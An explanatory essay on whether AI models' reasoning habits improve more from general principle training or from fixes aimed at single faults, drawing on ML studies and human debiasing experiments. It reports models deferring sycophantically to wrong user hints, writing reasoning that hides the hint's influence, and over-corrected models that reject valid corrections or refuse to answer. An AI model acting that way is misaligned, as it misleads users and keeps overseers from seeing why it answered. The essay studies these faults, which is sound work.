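# Do good reasoning habits in AI models come from general principles or from case-by-case corrections?

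## Principles, patches and what counts as transfer

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text. Developers train such models on enormous amounts of writing, then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Even capable models make recurring reasoning errors, such as deferring to a user's mistaken opinion, letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate toward it (known as anchoring), or stating a guess as firmly as a fact.

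A developer can fix these faults one at a time, as testers find them. Training or editing aimed at one named fault is a patch. The developer can also try principle training, which teaches a general norm of good reasoning, usually with the reasons for it, in the hope that the model will apply the norm to faults nobody tested. No one can list in advance every misleading influence a model will meet in public use, so it matters a great deal whether either kind of training also works on cases it didn't include.

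### One wrong hint

Suppose a user pastes in a multiple-choice question and the model correctly answers C. If the user adds the line "I think the answer is B" to the question, the model picks B.

That line is a cue, text that points to an answer while giving little or no evidence for it. A user's opinion is very weak evidence, since users are sometimes right, but it is nowhere near enough to overturn an answer the model had good grounds for. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with the user whatever the evidence. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested that sentence on small open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. When the sentence was included with the question, the models that had been through conversational training switched to the wrong option on 12 to 52% of the questions they otherwise got right. When the user said it after the model had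 answered, the range was 61 to 100%.

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) built a patch for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that period. They collected the model's own answers to ordinary questions, added a line to each question in which the user suggests an option, and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. Ten thousand such pairs were enough to make the model less biased toward the user's suggestion. This method, called consistency training, needs no answer key because the target is whatever the model answered without the suggestion. They picked the suggested options at random, so some were correct. If every suggestion had been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user proposes.

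For the same case, the principle might be to change an answer only in response to evidence. It would come with a reason, which is that people consult a model to find out something they don't already know, and a model that repeats their guess makes them more confident without telling them anything new. The training material could be essays explaining this, or conversations in which an assistant applies the principle to a disputed diagnosis, a bug report and a date in a history essay.

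### Four tests

Both remedies should fix the original prompt. The differences should appear elsewhere.

| Test | Patch | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| New question, same hint | Model keeps its answer | Model keeps its answer |
| Different misleading cue | Helps if the cue resembles the hint | Model keeps its answer |
| Correct hint with good support | Model may ignore it | Model takes it up |
| Different fault, such as overconfidence | No effect expected | Some improvement, if the norm is broad enough |

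The entries are what each remedy ought to do if it works as its supporters hope. Whether it does is an empirical matter.

Transfer is improvement on cases unlike those in training. The term comes from educational psychology. *Transfer of Learning* (Perkins and Salomon, 1992) distinguishes near transfer, between very similar contexts, from far transfer, between contexts that seem remote from each other. A mechanic who repairs a new car with a familiar engine design shows near transfer, while a chess player who applies "take control of the center" to politics shows far transfer. In the running example, improvement on a new question with the same hint would be near transfer, and a drop in overconfidence would be far transfer.

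Transfer to a different cue falls somewhere between near and far, depending on the cue. "Are you sure?" names no option but still comes from the user. Chua and colleagues also used a cue that expressed no opinion: a black square next to the correct answer in each worked example, and then next to a wrong answer in the real question. It is hard to say whether that is near or far from "I think the answer is B". Perkins and Salomon concede that "near" and "far" "resist precise codification". *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of a century of research on transfer, lists nine dimensions along which transfer can vary and calls a single effect size for far transfer misguided. A claim that training "generalizes" therefore means little unless we know what it generalizes to.

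The tests also have to be held-out, meaning that the developer kept their material out of training. Otherwise, a good score may just reflect memory. Chua and colleagues trained on three sets of questions and tested mainly on four others, and they trained on only one of their nine kinds of misleading influence.

A remedy can pass the first test and still be brittle, meaning that the trained improvement fails when the wording, position or setting changes, or when later training overwrites it. For example, the user might write "B looks right to me" or put the hint after the question. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists brittleness among the weaknesses of earlier fixes for sycophancy, which performed worse after minor changes to the prompt. Position alone can matter a great deal,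 as the gap between 12–52% and 61–100% suggests. Yao and colleagues trace the two behaviors to different stages of training, so a patch for hints inside the question could plausibly leave the model's response to a follow-up message unchanged.

The third test detects over-correction, in which a model loses a useful response along with the fault. A model that ignored every hint could pass the other tests because it would never follow a wrong one. Developers want selectivity, which means resisting misleading influences while still following sound ones.

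Over-correction can be severe. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 only to resist persuasion. They then gave it dialogues in which its current answer was wrong and its partner offered the right one. The model ended on the right answer 61.5% of the time before training and 13.67% afterward. It did not get better at defending correct answers on the same balanced test, where its accuracy went from 54.5% to 50.7%. Those results varied widely between training runs, some of which produced a model that refused to answer questions at all. Training on an even mix of good and bad persuasion raised both scores, to 68.7% for accepting corrections and 80.4% for holding on to correct answers. This mixed training also used only cases, without any written norm.

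Released models differ in the same way. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, compared how often models adopt an answer proposed by the user with how often they adopt one from a source described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the reliable source 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus's low rate of following the user therefore mostly reflects a reluctance to change its answer at all, rather than good judgment about whom to believe. Sonnet distinguishes more between the two sources, with a gap of 20 points against 6 for Opus, but it defers to users far too often.

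The hint in the third test has to be supported as well as correct. Shapira and colleagues argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, because the model has no access to the answer key, and a credible source can be wrong or a wild guess right. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) applies this standard. In its hardest condition, the model's original answer, the user's unsupported answer and the answer in a supplied document all differ, so the reply shows whether the model kept its answer, deferred to the user or followed the document. The documents are deliberately counterfactual, and the scoring still counts the document's answer as the target.

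Yao and colleagues measure how strongly a model favors answer C over answer B by its lead, log p(C) − log p(B), where p is the probability the model gives each option before any hint. A hint toward B reduces that lead, and the model switches to B only if the reduction is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a hint reduces the lead by 1.5. If the model gives C a probability of 0.5 and B 0.2, the lead is about 0.9 and the answer changes to B. If it gives C 0.8 and B 0.1, the lead is about 2.1 and the same hint doesn't change the answer.

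So a patch could pass the first test by making the model more confident in everything. The model would then hold to its wrong answers as firmly as its right ones. It would also do worse on the fourth test, because overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often one is right. Interference occurs when correcting one fault worsens another fault or a general ability. Perkins and Salomon describe a human counterpart, negative transfer, as when people carry the word order of their native language into a new one. The easiest way to check for lost ability is to ask the same questions without the hint and see whether accuracy has dropped. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) does this alongside its test of sycophancy.

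The fourth test is difficult for principles too. A model could follow "Change an answer only for evidence" exactly and still claim to be 99% sure of everything, because that principle only covers changing answers. "Hold each belief as strongly as the evidence supports" would cover both overconfidence and changing answers without evidence. How far we should expect a principle to transfer depends on its wording.

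### Where training can put a remedy in

Language models go through several stages of training, and the stages suit different remedies.

**Pretraining** is by far the largest training stage. The model learns to predict the next token across a huge and varied body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of models released with the data and code for every stage, reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens. This stage produces a base model, which continues text and has had no systematic training as an assistant. Principles can enter at this stage through documents in the training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added text about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining of 6.9-billion-parameter models, and scores for misaligned behavior fell from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened this effect but did not erase it. They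 measured conduct, so the result doesn't show whether such documents can also instill reasoning habits. Faults also enter during pretraining. Yao and colleagues found that base models already lean toward an answer that someone in the prompt endorses.

**Midtraining** comes between pretraining and the conversational stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for an intermediate phase with more specialized data, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, with more code and mathematics and some examples of worked reasoning. This stage is well suited to teaching a principle through documents that explain it. Some developers could draw these documents from a model spec they already have, which is a written account of how the model should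 behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's.

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate example responses, typically in conversations. Chua and colleagues apply their patch at this stage, training the model to answer a question that contains a hint as it would without the hint. Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a principle if the example responses explain why the assistant kept or changed its answer.

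In **reinforcement learning**, the model writes its own responses instead of learning from fixed examples. A grader or an automatic test scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A patch would reward the model for keeping the right answer after a wrong hint, while principle training would have the grader apply the written norm to many kinds of conversation. Shapira and colleagues point to earlier findings that people, and the scoring models that imitate their preferences, rate agreeable responses more highly, so training for approval can reward the fault in the running example.

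A remedy can span more than one stage of training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) combined documents, example conversations and reinforcement learning to improve ethical conduct, and they report that each contributed.

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain of thought. This usually helps, but it can also hide a fault. In an example from Chua and colleagues, GPT-3.5 reasoned without a hint that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants. With a hint toward another option, it reasoned that oil breaks down and increases those nutrients. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, and the model mentioned the user's suggestion as an influence in only about 4% of the cases checked for this kind of hint. The amount of reasoning also changes what a test measures. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both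 corrected mistakes and abandoned right answers when a user pushes back, and finds that the balance between them depends on how much the model may write before answering. Yao and colleagues took their measurements from a single answer letter, so their results may not carry over to a model that writes a page of reasoning first.

### Two ends of a range

Patches and principles are harder to separate than the running example suggests. People need cases to tell what a written norm requires, and Kutasov and colleagues, who favor teaching reasons, say that combining principles with demonstrations appears to work best. Even principles can work much like patches when they are listed without reasons. Anthropic dropped an earlier constitution (its name for a model spec) made of standalone principles because it came to think that models need to know the reasons behind principles to apply them to new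 situations.

A catalogue of cases can also teach something general if it is varied enough. Perkins and Salomon describe two routes to transfer in people. On the "low road", extensive and varied practice builds responses that similar situations trigger almost automatically. On the "high road", the learner deliberately abstracts a principle and looks for places to use it. A good patch relies roughly on the low road. When Chua and colleagues wrote their hint in 64 slightly different ways, biased reasoning on influences outside the training set fell by 37%, compared with 20% for a single wording. Variety also helps in ordinary problem-solving. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared a model fine-tuned on more varied worked solutions with one fine-tuned on similar solutions. On problem types absent from fine-tuning, the share of problems solved at least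 once in eight tries was 16.9 percentage points higher for the first model. Both models were trained on those types in a later round of reinforcement learning, so the result is evidence that variety gives later training a better start, and only indirect evidence about transfer to wholly new problems.

A narrow patch may also teach an unintended general lesson. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever emotional topics come up. A model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't serve the person might generalize to caring more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. This is the developer's stated concern, and the document reports no experiment testing it. The same could happen with hints. Thousands of examples of answers that don't change in response to a hint might teach a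 model to weigh the evidence, or they might teach it that users don't know anything. The third test can distinguish between these lessons, but the first cannot.

### Cognitive bias and social bias

The word "bias" has several meanings in this literature. A cognitive bias is a systematic error of reasoning, such as anchoring or reversing a preference when the same choice is reworded. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested eight of these in 45 models and found responses consistent with the bias in 17.8 to 57.3% of instances. A social bias is stereotyping, such as assuming from someone's age or ethnicity that they committed a theft when the story doesn't say who did it. Chua and colleagues use "bias" for any feature of a prompt that sways the answer without appearing in the model's explanation.

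A fix for one kind of bias may not affect the others, and the scores for each kind can mislead in different ways. *CogBias* (2026) combines social biases in one benchmark with errors of judgment, sensitivity to the order of information, and habits such as picking the first option on a list. The models often refused to answer the ambiguous social questions, which kept stereotypes out of their replies but didn't show that they reasoned any better. Sycophancy is social in that it involves another person, but the fault in the running example is cognitive, because the model gave an unsupported opinion too much weight.

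## Theoretical reasons to expect transfer or its absence

How much weight a user's opinion deserves depends on how often that user is right. Training examples may contain no information about this, which makes it hard to know what a model has learned from a case-by-case correction.

### Two lessons that fit the same examples

Suppose a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly on its own. One group of users suggests answers that are right 20% of the time. Another group, perhaps specialists asking about their own field, suggests answers that are right 80% of the time. If the model always keeps its own answer, it scores 60% with either group. If it always takes the suggestion, it scores 20% with the first group and 80% with the second. Training on the first group alone therefore favors ignoring suggestions, but with the specialists this scores 20 points lower than deferring. Training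 on the specialists alone favors deferring, but with the first group this scores 40 points lower than ignoring suggestions.

A model that weighs each hint can do better than one that follows either fixed habit. Suppose its 60% accuracy is an average over two equally common kinds of question, one it gets right 95% of the time and one where it guesses and is right 25% of the time. Suppose also that it can tell them apart. With the specialists, it should keep its answer on the first kind and take the suggestion on the second, for an average accuracy of 87.5%.

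| Habit | Hints right 20% of the time | Hints right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep own answer | 60% | 60% |
| Always take the hint | 20% | 80% |
| Weigh the hint against own confidence | 61% | 87.5% |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the correct weight for a user's hint. Suppose there are k options, users are right with probability h, and their mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options. A hint toward B should then reduce the model's lead for C over B, measured in log probabilities as before, by ln[(k − 1)h / (1 − h)]. With four options and h = 0.8, the reduction is ln 12, or about 2.5. With h = 0.25 it is zero, because a user who is right a quarter of the time does no better than chance. With h = 0.2 it is slightly negative, because the hint is then weak evidence against the option it names, which explains the extra point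 in the table. The reduction of 1.5 in the earlier example would be correct for a user who is right 60% of the time. A model that applied it to every user would give too much weight to hints from people who are guessing and too little to hints from specialists.

Now suppose a developer picks the suggested options at random, as Chua and colleagues did for their patch. A hint chosen at random from four options gives no evidence about the right answer, so "ignore users' guesses" and "weigh guesses by their evidence" lead to the same answer on every training example. No amount of such data can favor one over the other. This problem is usually called underspecification, meaning that the data fit several lessons that disagree about new cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists it among the reasons OpenAI's released models depart from its written intentions. A model can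 give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

Defenders of patches can reply that the fault lies in the data. If training includes both kinds of user, with enough information to distinguish them, the two lessons lead to different responses. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used a mix of good and bad persuasion in roughly this way. But developers can only vary what they have thought of, so each new contrast rules out some unintended lessons and leaves others. For example, if every reliable user in the training data mentions a profession, the model might learn to defer to anyone who mentions one.

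A written principle can state the intended lesson explicitly. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing already has some grasp of what "evidence" means, so the principle "weigh guesses by their evidence" may direct it to a distinction that individual corrections leave unclear. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect principles to transfer further than case-by-case corrections.

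Teaching a principle is far from guaranteeing transfer, though, because the model still has to learn to act on it, and developers teach that largely through more examples and more grading. The model could learn to recite the principle while deferring as before, or to apply it only in conversations that resemble the training ones. A principle also can't supply missing facts. If the two groups of users are equally common and the model can't tell them apart, the best it can do is treat each hint as equally likely to be right or wrong. OpenAI points out that this ignorance is normal, since an assistant sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation.

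### Faults nobody has listed

Case-by-case correction requires someone to identify each fault first, and even the list of human reasoning faults is incomplete. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began the research program on heuristics and biases in the early 1970s. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies of individual differences in such biases and found tasks measuring 41 biases. It found no attempt to measure individual differences in the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. Language models have further faults, such as choosing an answer because it has a black square next to it.

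Patches may also affect one another. With n patches, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could interact, so doubling the number of patches roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Ten patches form 45 pairs and 50 form 1,225. One patch for each of the 41 human biases would form 820. Some problems might appear only when three patches combine, and 50 patches form 19,600 groups of three.

A developer doesn't have to test every pair of patches separately. They can train all 50 patches together and run 50 tests on the resulting model, one for each fault. If a fault has become worse, its test will show this, whichever patch is responsible. The number of pairs matters mainly when the developer has to find the cause. Many pairs may not interact, and only experiments can show how many do. Unlisted faults are a more serious problem for patching, because nobody has a test for them.

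A principle can cover a fault that no rule lists, but it is often vague. If a user writes, "I'm a nurse, and I think it's B," that is surely evidence when the question is about dressing a wound, and hardly evidence when it is about tax law. Between those extremes, two people grading the model's reply against the principle "change an answer only for evidence" could reasonably disagree. The rule "keep your answer unless the user supplies an argument or a source" settles such cases, though it may settle them wrongly, since a nurse's opinion about wounds carries some weight. Anyone can check whether the model followed the rule, so a developer can find out when training has failed.

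### What Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen

The two companies have published different positions on this tradeoff. In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues grant that clear rules are more predictable than judgment, make violations easier to identify, and make a model harder to manipulate. But they object that rules often don't cover every situation and can lead to poor outcomes when a model follows them rigidly. They generally prefer to cultivate judgment, partly because they consider Claude capable enough to work without a rigid checklist, as an experienced professional does.

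Their other reason is that they think good judgment combined with a few well-understood rules will "generalize better" than rules imposed without explanation. This is the company's current understanding, and the constitution is mainly about ethical conduct, though parts of it cover reasoning. For example, its standard of honesty includes calibration, meaning that Claude should not convey more or less confidence than it has.

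OpenAI puts more emphasis on explicit instructions. It calls "Be honest" a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". OpenAI wants its Model Spec to be definite enough that one reader can write a reply to a realistic prompt and another can recognize that the reply clearly follows or breaks the spec. For instance, when honesty conflicts with warmth, the assistant should be polite but not tell white lies. Guo and Wolfe describe an evaluation suite that tests as many of the spec's statements as possible with a small number of representative examples.

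Several of OpenAI's reasons for publishing explicit rules have little to do with how models learn. A public text lets outsiders tell whether a surprising behavior is a mistake or a choice, and it gives OpenAI's staff a shared vocabulary. A reason more relevant to transfer is that explicit rules can help a model that isn't capable enough to derive the right behavior from a general principle. OpenAI considers this help less and less necessary. For example, the spec used to advise models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, but newer models learn to do so through reinforcement learning.

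OpenAI also concedes that intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics. Its case for rules is largely about questions of value, where people disagree about the right answer. That case is weaker for reasoning habits that can be checked objectively than it is for ethics. For example, we can measure whether a model's 80%-confident answers are right 80% of the time. Other reasoning habits, such as how bluntly a model tells users that they are mistaken, still involve questions of value.

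Both companies mix the two approaches. Askell and colleagues include seven hard constraints that no argument is supposed to override, such as never giving serious help to people who want to build weapons capable of mass casualties. They also allow for narrower guidelines, such as advice on how to weigh search results of differing reliability, which resembles the problem of the user's hint. OpenAI gives models lists of considerations to balance in gray areas. It expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on broad skills, such as communicating uncertainty well, and it doesn't think rules can always capture those skills.

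Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude and uses it in training, whereas OpenAI wrote its spec primarily for people. The spec describes the behavior OpenAI wants but not how to produce it, so the company's preference for explicit rules doesn't mean that it trains its models through case-by-case corrections. Experiments that vary the rules and reasons a model learns are better evidence about transfer than either company's preference.

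### Whether biases share a cause

If many reasoning faults have one cause, a remedy for that cause should also help with faults that nobody has listed. Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, propose a common mechanism for 17 human biases. They trace these biases to six beliefs that people hold by default, such as "I make correct assessments" and "My experience is a reasonable reference", combined with a general tendency to search for, interpret and remember information in ways that fit their existing beliefs. For example, a nervous speaker starts from her own nervousness, notices how fast she is talking, overlooks how calm her hands are, and concludes that everyone can tell she is nervous. According to Oeberst and Imhoff, people who overestimate how many others share their opinions also start from the belief that their own experience is a reasonable reference.

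If this is right, one remedy could work for many biases. The best candidate is "consider the opposite", deliberately looking for arguments against one's current view. Oeberst and Imhoff cite studies in which it reduced confirmation bias, anchoring and hindsight bias (the impression, after an event, that one could have predicted it). They predict that it would reduce all the biases on their list if people applied it to the underlying belief, and they accept that repeated failures would count against their theory. The equivalent for a language model would be training it to look for evidence against whichever answer it favors.

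The theory also predicts that people prone to one bias will be prone to others that rest on the same belief. Psychologists study such patterns with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations among many test scores. The results so far mostly count against a single general trait. Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, tested 243 students on seven biases and found correlations below 0.20. Two tests with a correlation of 0.20 share only 4% of their variance. Noise in the tests can't explain much of this. Six of the seven had reliabilities above 0.70, and correcting for noise of that size raises a correlation of 0.20 to at most 0.29, or about 8% of the variance. Teovanović (2016), in *Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, says he expected weak correlations because different biases arise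 in different environments.

Later studies give somewhat more support to a general trait. Erceg, Galić and Bubić, in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, found a single factor in two studies, but it was weak, explaining only a modest share of the variance. People who scored high on it tended to be good with numbers and actively open-minded, which roughly means willing to consider evidence against their own views. Grimm and Richter (2024), in *Rational thinking as a general cognitive ability*, gave 299 people four tests and found a general factor alongside more specific ones. All four tests involve overriding a quick intuitive answer, so a common factor is less surprising there than among seven different biases.

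The choice of tests affects the results. *Individual differences in decision-making* describes a literature in which studies using one standard set of six tasks support a general decision-making competence and studies of heuristics and biases challenge it. *Dimensions of decision-making* (2019) found three groups of biases, with anchoring in a group separate from the others. *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* found that even different tests of the same biases can produce very different factors. Overall, the human data support at most a weak general factor.

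That is a problem for anyone who expects one trait called "rationality" to explain everything, but it doesn't refute Oeberst and Imhoff. Of the seven biases that Teovanović and colleagues tested, only outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) is on Oeberst and Imhoff's list of 17. Correlations also measure only how people differ. If everyone favored their existing beliefs to about the same degree, that tendency could cause many biases without making them correlate, and a remedy for it would still help with all of them. But confirmation bias may itself be several independent tendencies rather than one, a question that *On a generality of confirmation bias* treats as open.

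These possibilities have different consequences for training:

- If faults share a cause, a principle aimed at that cause should transfer. A patch might transfer too, if training on one symptom happened to change the cause. Interference would also be a greater danger, because changing a shared process to fix one fault could make another worse.
- If the causes are separate, neither remedy should transfer far, and developers would need a long catalogue. Their patches would at least be less likely to disturb one another.
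- If the common part is mostly numeracy and open-mindedness, as Erceg and colleagues found, teaching those two things might achieve most of the transfer available.

General ability may also be the common part. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) reports on research that ties rational decision-making very closely to general intelligence. If that held for models, more capable ones would reason better without either general principles or case-by-case corrections. But Teovanović and colleagues found correlations below 0.25 between their bias measures and intelligence, so the human evidence conflicts on this point as well. Whether faults occur together across AI models is a separate question that requires measuring the models.

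A shared cause wouldn't necessarily make "consider the opposite" the right remedy for sycophancy. The human biases on Oeberst and Imhoff's list come from holding on to a belief, whereas a sycophantic model gives up its belief too easily. In *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning*, Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025) compare their theory with Dan Simon and Stephen Read's rival theory that people try to make their beliefs and information cohere. People can reinterpret new information to fit an old belief or change the belief to fit the information. Oeberst and colleagues suggest that reinterpretation is more likely when the belief is strong, but some of their specific predictions remain untested.

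When a model abandons a correct answer because a user objects, it is changing its belief, so training it to doubt its current answer could easily make this worse. The principle would have to apply to the user's claim as well as the model's own. "Hold each belief as strongly as the evidence supports" applies to both, but "consider the opposite" by itself does not.

### Criticism aimed only at others

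Teaching people about biases can also backfire, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, argued in the 2007 essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*. Someone who learns about overconfidence and motivated reasoning may raise them as objections only to conclusions they already dislike. Since some such objection fits almost any argument, they can dismiss nearly everything that might have changed their mind. They could end up with less accurate beliefs than if they had never heard of biases.

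The bias blind spot, people's tendency to see bias in others much more than in themselves, gives a reason to expect such uneven use. Oeberst and Imhoff derive it from the belief "I make correct assessments", which people hold about themselves but not about others. When two people disagree, each can then conclude that the other must be biased. Oeberst and Imhoff give the same explanation for the hostile media bias, in which partisans on opposite sides of a conflict see the same news report as biased against their own side.

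However, people are partly aware of their own biases. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, compared participants' reports of how much each bias had influenced them with its actual influence. The correlations were between 0.3 and 0.45, and many participants were almost perfectly aware.

Awareness is not enough to correct a bias. Oeberst and Imhoff cite many studies in which people knew about a bias, wanted to avoid it, and had the opportunity, but failed anyway. This is partly because people who try to disregard information often can't tell how much it has already affected them. Thinking for longer can even make a bias worse if all the extra thinking supports the original view. Oeberst and Imhoff therefore recommend a specific procedure, such as searching for counterarguments, over general advice to be careful.

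For language models, the argument counts mainly against principle training that teaches facts about biases without teaching the model to check its own answers. A model trained on many documents about anchoring might tell a user who correctly disputes its estimate that the user is anchored on the wrong number. A case-by-case correction for anchoring avoids this failure because it doesn't teach the model the vocabulary to make that accusation. But such corrections can make a model one-sided in other ways, as with the Llama model trained only to resist persuasion. A developer could test for uneven criticism by showing the model the same flawed argument twice, once as the user's and once as its own earlier reply, and comparing how often it finds the flaw in each case.

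## Human experiments on teaching general rules of reasoning

In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported experiments in which people practiced a narrow skill, such as estimating the areas of rectangles, and then tried related ones, such as estimating the areas of other shapes. The practice helped much less with the new tasks. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that training on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements. This counted against the doctrine of formal discipline, which held that studying an abstract system such as logic or Latin grammar improves thinking in general. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett complain that twentieth-century psychologists rejected that doctrine on rather little evidence. In the 1980s Richard Nisbett and several collaborators tested the doctrine again.

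### Teaching the law of large numbers

The law of large numbers states that a larger random sample tends to give a better estimate of the population it comes from. People use a rough version of this rule, but inconsistently. Most would distrust a poll of five voters, but many would choose a college after one pleasant visit.

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, recruited 347 adults and high school students in New Jersey and randomly chose what each small group would learn:

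- The rule group read four pages about samples and populations. They then watched the experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn in which 70% were blue.
- The examples group read three everyday problems, each followed by an analysis that applied the law.
- A third group received both kinds of training, which took about 25 minutes.
- A fourth group read only a brief statement of the law with a one-sentence illustration, and a fifth received no training.

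Everyone then wrote answers to the same 18 problems. Six involved obvious chance, such as slot machines, six involved measurable things, such as car repairs or athletic results, and six involved personal impressions, such as how much a student would like a college. In one problem, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which pays better. Saying that the old man might be lying counted as a non-statistical answer, while saying that Keith had seen too few plays counted as a good statistical one.

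The law applied to 15 of the problems, with these results:

| Training | Answers using a statistical idea | Share of those that used it well | Good statistical answers, out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| Brief statement only | 44% | 58% | 25% |
| Rule | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Examples | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Rule and examples | 64% | 71% | 46% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The full training doubled the share of good answers, and the rule and the examples contributed about equally. Their effects overlapped very little. If each had independently raised the odds of a statistical answer, the group with both would have given statistical answers about 67% of the time, close to the 64% observed.

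The examples all came from the measurable category, but they helped just as much on problems about slot machines and college choices. A second experiment, with 166 students at the University of Michigan, tested this more thoroughly. Three groups each learned the rule with examples from a different category. They gave statistical answers 72 to 81% of the time, compared with 53% for untrained students, and no group did especially well on the category its examples came from. A defender of Thorndike and Woodworth could count the rule itself as the element these problems share, but their theory would then no longer predict narrow transfer.

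The rule group and the examples group both learned from a mix of principle and example, so they correspond only roughly to principle training and case-by-case correction. The rule group's training included a concrete example, the urn. The examples group's worked problems all named the law and explained how it applied, so that group resembles a model fine-tuned on responses that explain their reasoning. No group saw only problems and correct answers, which would have been the closest match to training away one fault at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how far corrections without explanations transfer in people.

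Fong and colleagues also gave people seven problems on which they could over-correct, by criticizing the sample size when the sample was large enough. Almost nobody did so on three of these, and on a fourth about 10% did, whatever their training. On the remaining three, the rate was about 16% among trained people and 10% among the others. On one of those three, about a tax auditor who had checked 4,000 returns, people who had learned only the rule made the mistake more often than people who had seen examples. Fong and colleagues think this is because one of the examples included a large enough sample, while the rule training didn't specify how large a sample needs to be. Examples can show where a rule stops applying, which a short statement of the rule may leave out.

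Fong and colleagues deliberately chose problems that some untrained people already answer statistically. Even on problems about personal impressions, slightly over 20% of untrained answers were statistical. The training may therefore have strengthened a rule people partly knew. The researchers accept that a short session might not help with problems that almost nobody gets right.

### Testing without a reminder, and after a delay

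Trained participants read in the test booklet that the law might help with many of the problems. People who received this reminder with only a brief statement of the law did no better than untrained people. But the reminder could have helped the trained groups use what they had just learned, and people usually don't get such reminders outside a laboratory.

Fong and colleagues therefore ran another test by telephone. They called 193 male students enrolled in introductory statistics, half in the first week of the course and half in the last, and said the call was a survey of opinions about sports. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A good statistical answer is that he won the award in an exceptional year, and exceptional years rarely repeat. At the start of the course 16% gave a statistical explanation, and at the end 37% did. On a question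 about high batting averages early in the season, the share rose from 50% to 70%. The researchers found no effect on two other questions and could not explain why.

This is better evidence of transfer than the laboratory sessions gave, because none of the students suspected a connection with their course. But the transfer was incomplete. After a term of statistics, 63% of the students still explained the rookie's decline without any statistical idea, for example by saying he had stopped trying as hard.

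Truong (2022) found that training with Venn diagrams to reduce conjunction errors transferred to new problems even when participants didn't know what the training was for. People make a conjunction error when they judge a combination of two things more likely than one of them alone. In the standard problem, they read a description of a woman named Linda and rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". Venn diagrams show why this is wrong, because the overlap of two circles can't be larger than either circle.

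Fong and Nisbett (1991), in *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning*, taught people the law of large numbers with examples from one of two domains, then tested them on both. According to the summary by Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, people did equally well in both domains immediately after training, but two weeks later they did better in the domain their examples had come from. So a test on the day of training can overestimate how broadly people will apply a rule later.

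Fong and Nisbett still considered the benefits largely independent of the training domain. Ploger and Wilson (1991) replied in *Statistical Reasoning* that the improvement was statistically significant, but most students did not apply the training to the problems. Both claims can be true, because a rule can help equally in two domains even if most people don't use it in either. For someone deciding whether to rely on such training, Ploger and Wilson's point probably matters more.

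### Why logic was harder to teach

The same research group had much less success teaching formal logic. They used the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces are A, B, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 4 on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule holds.

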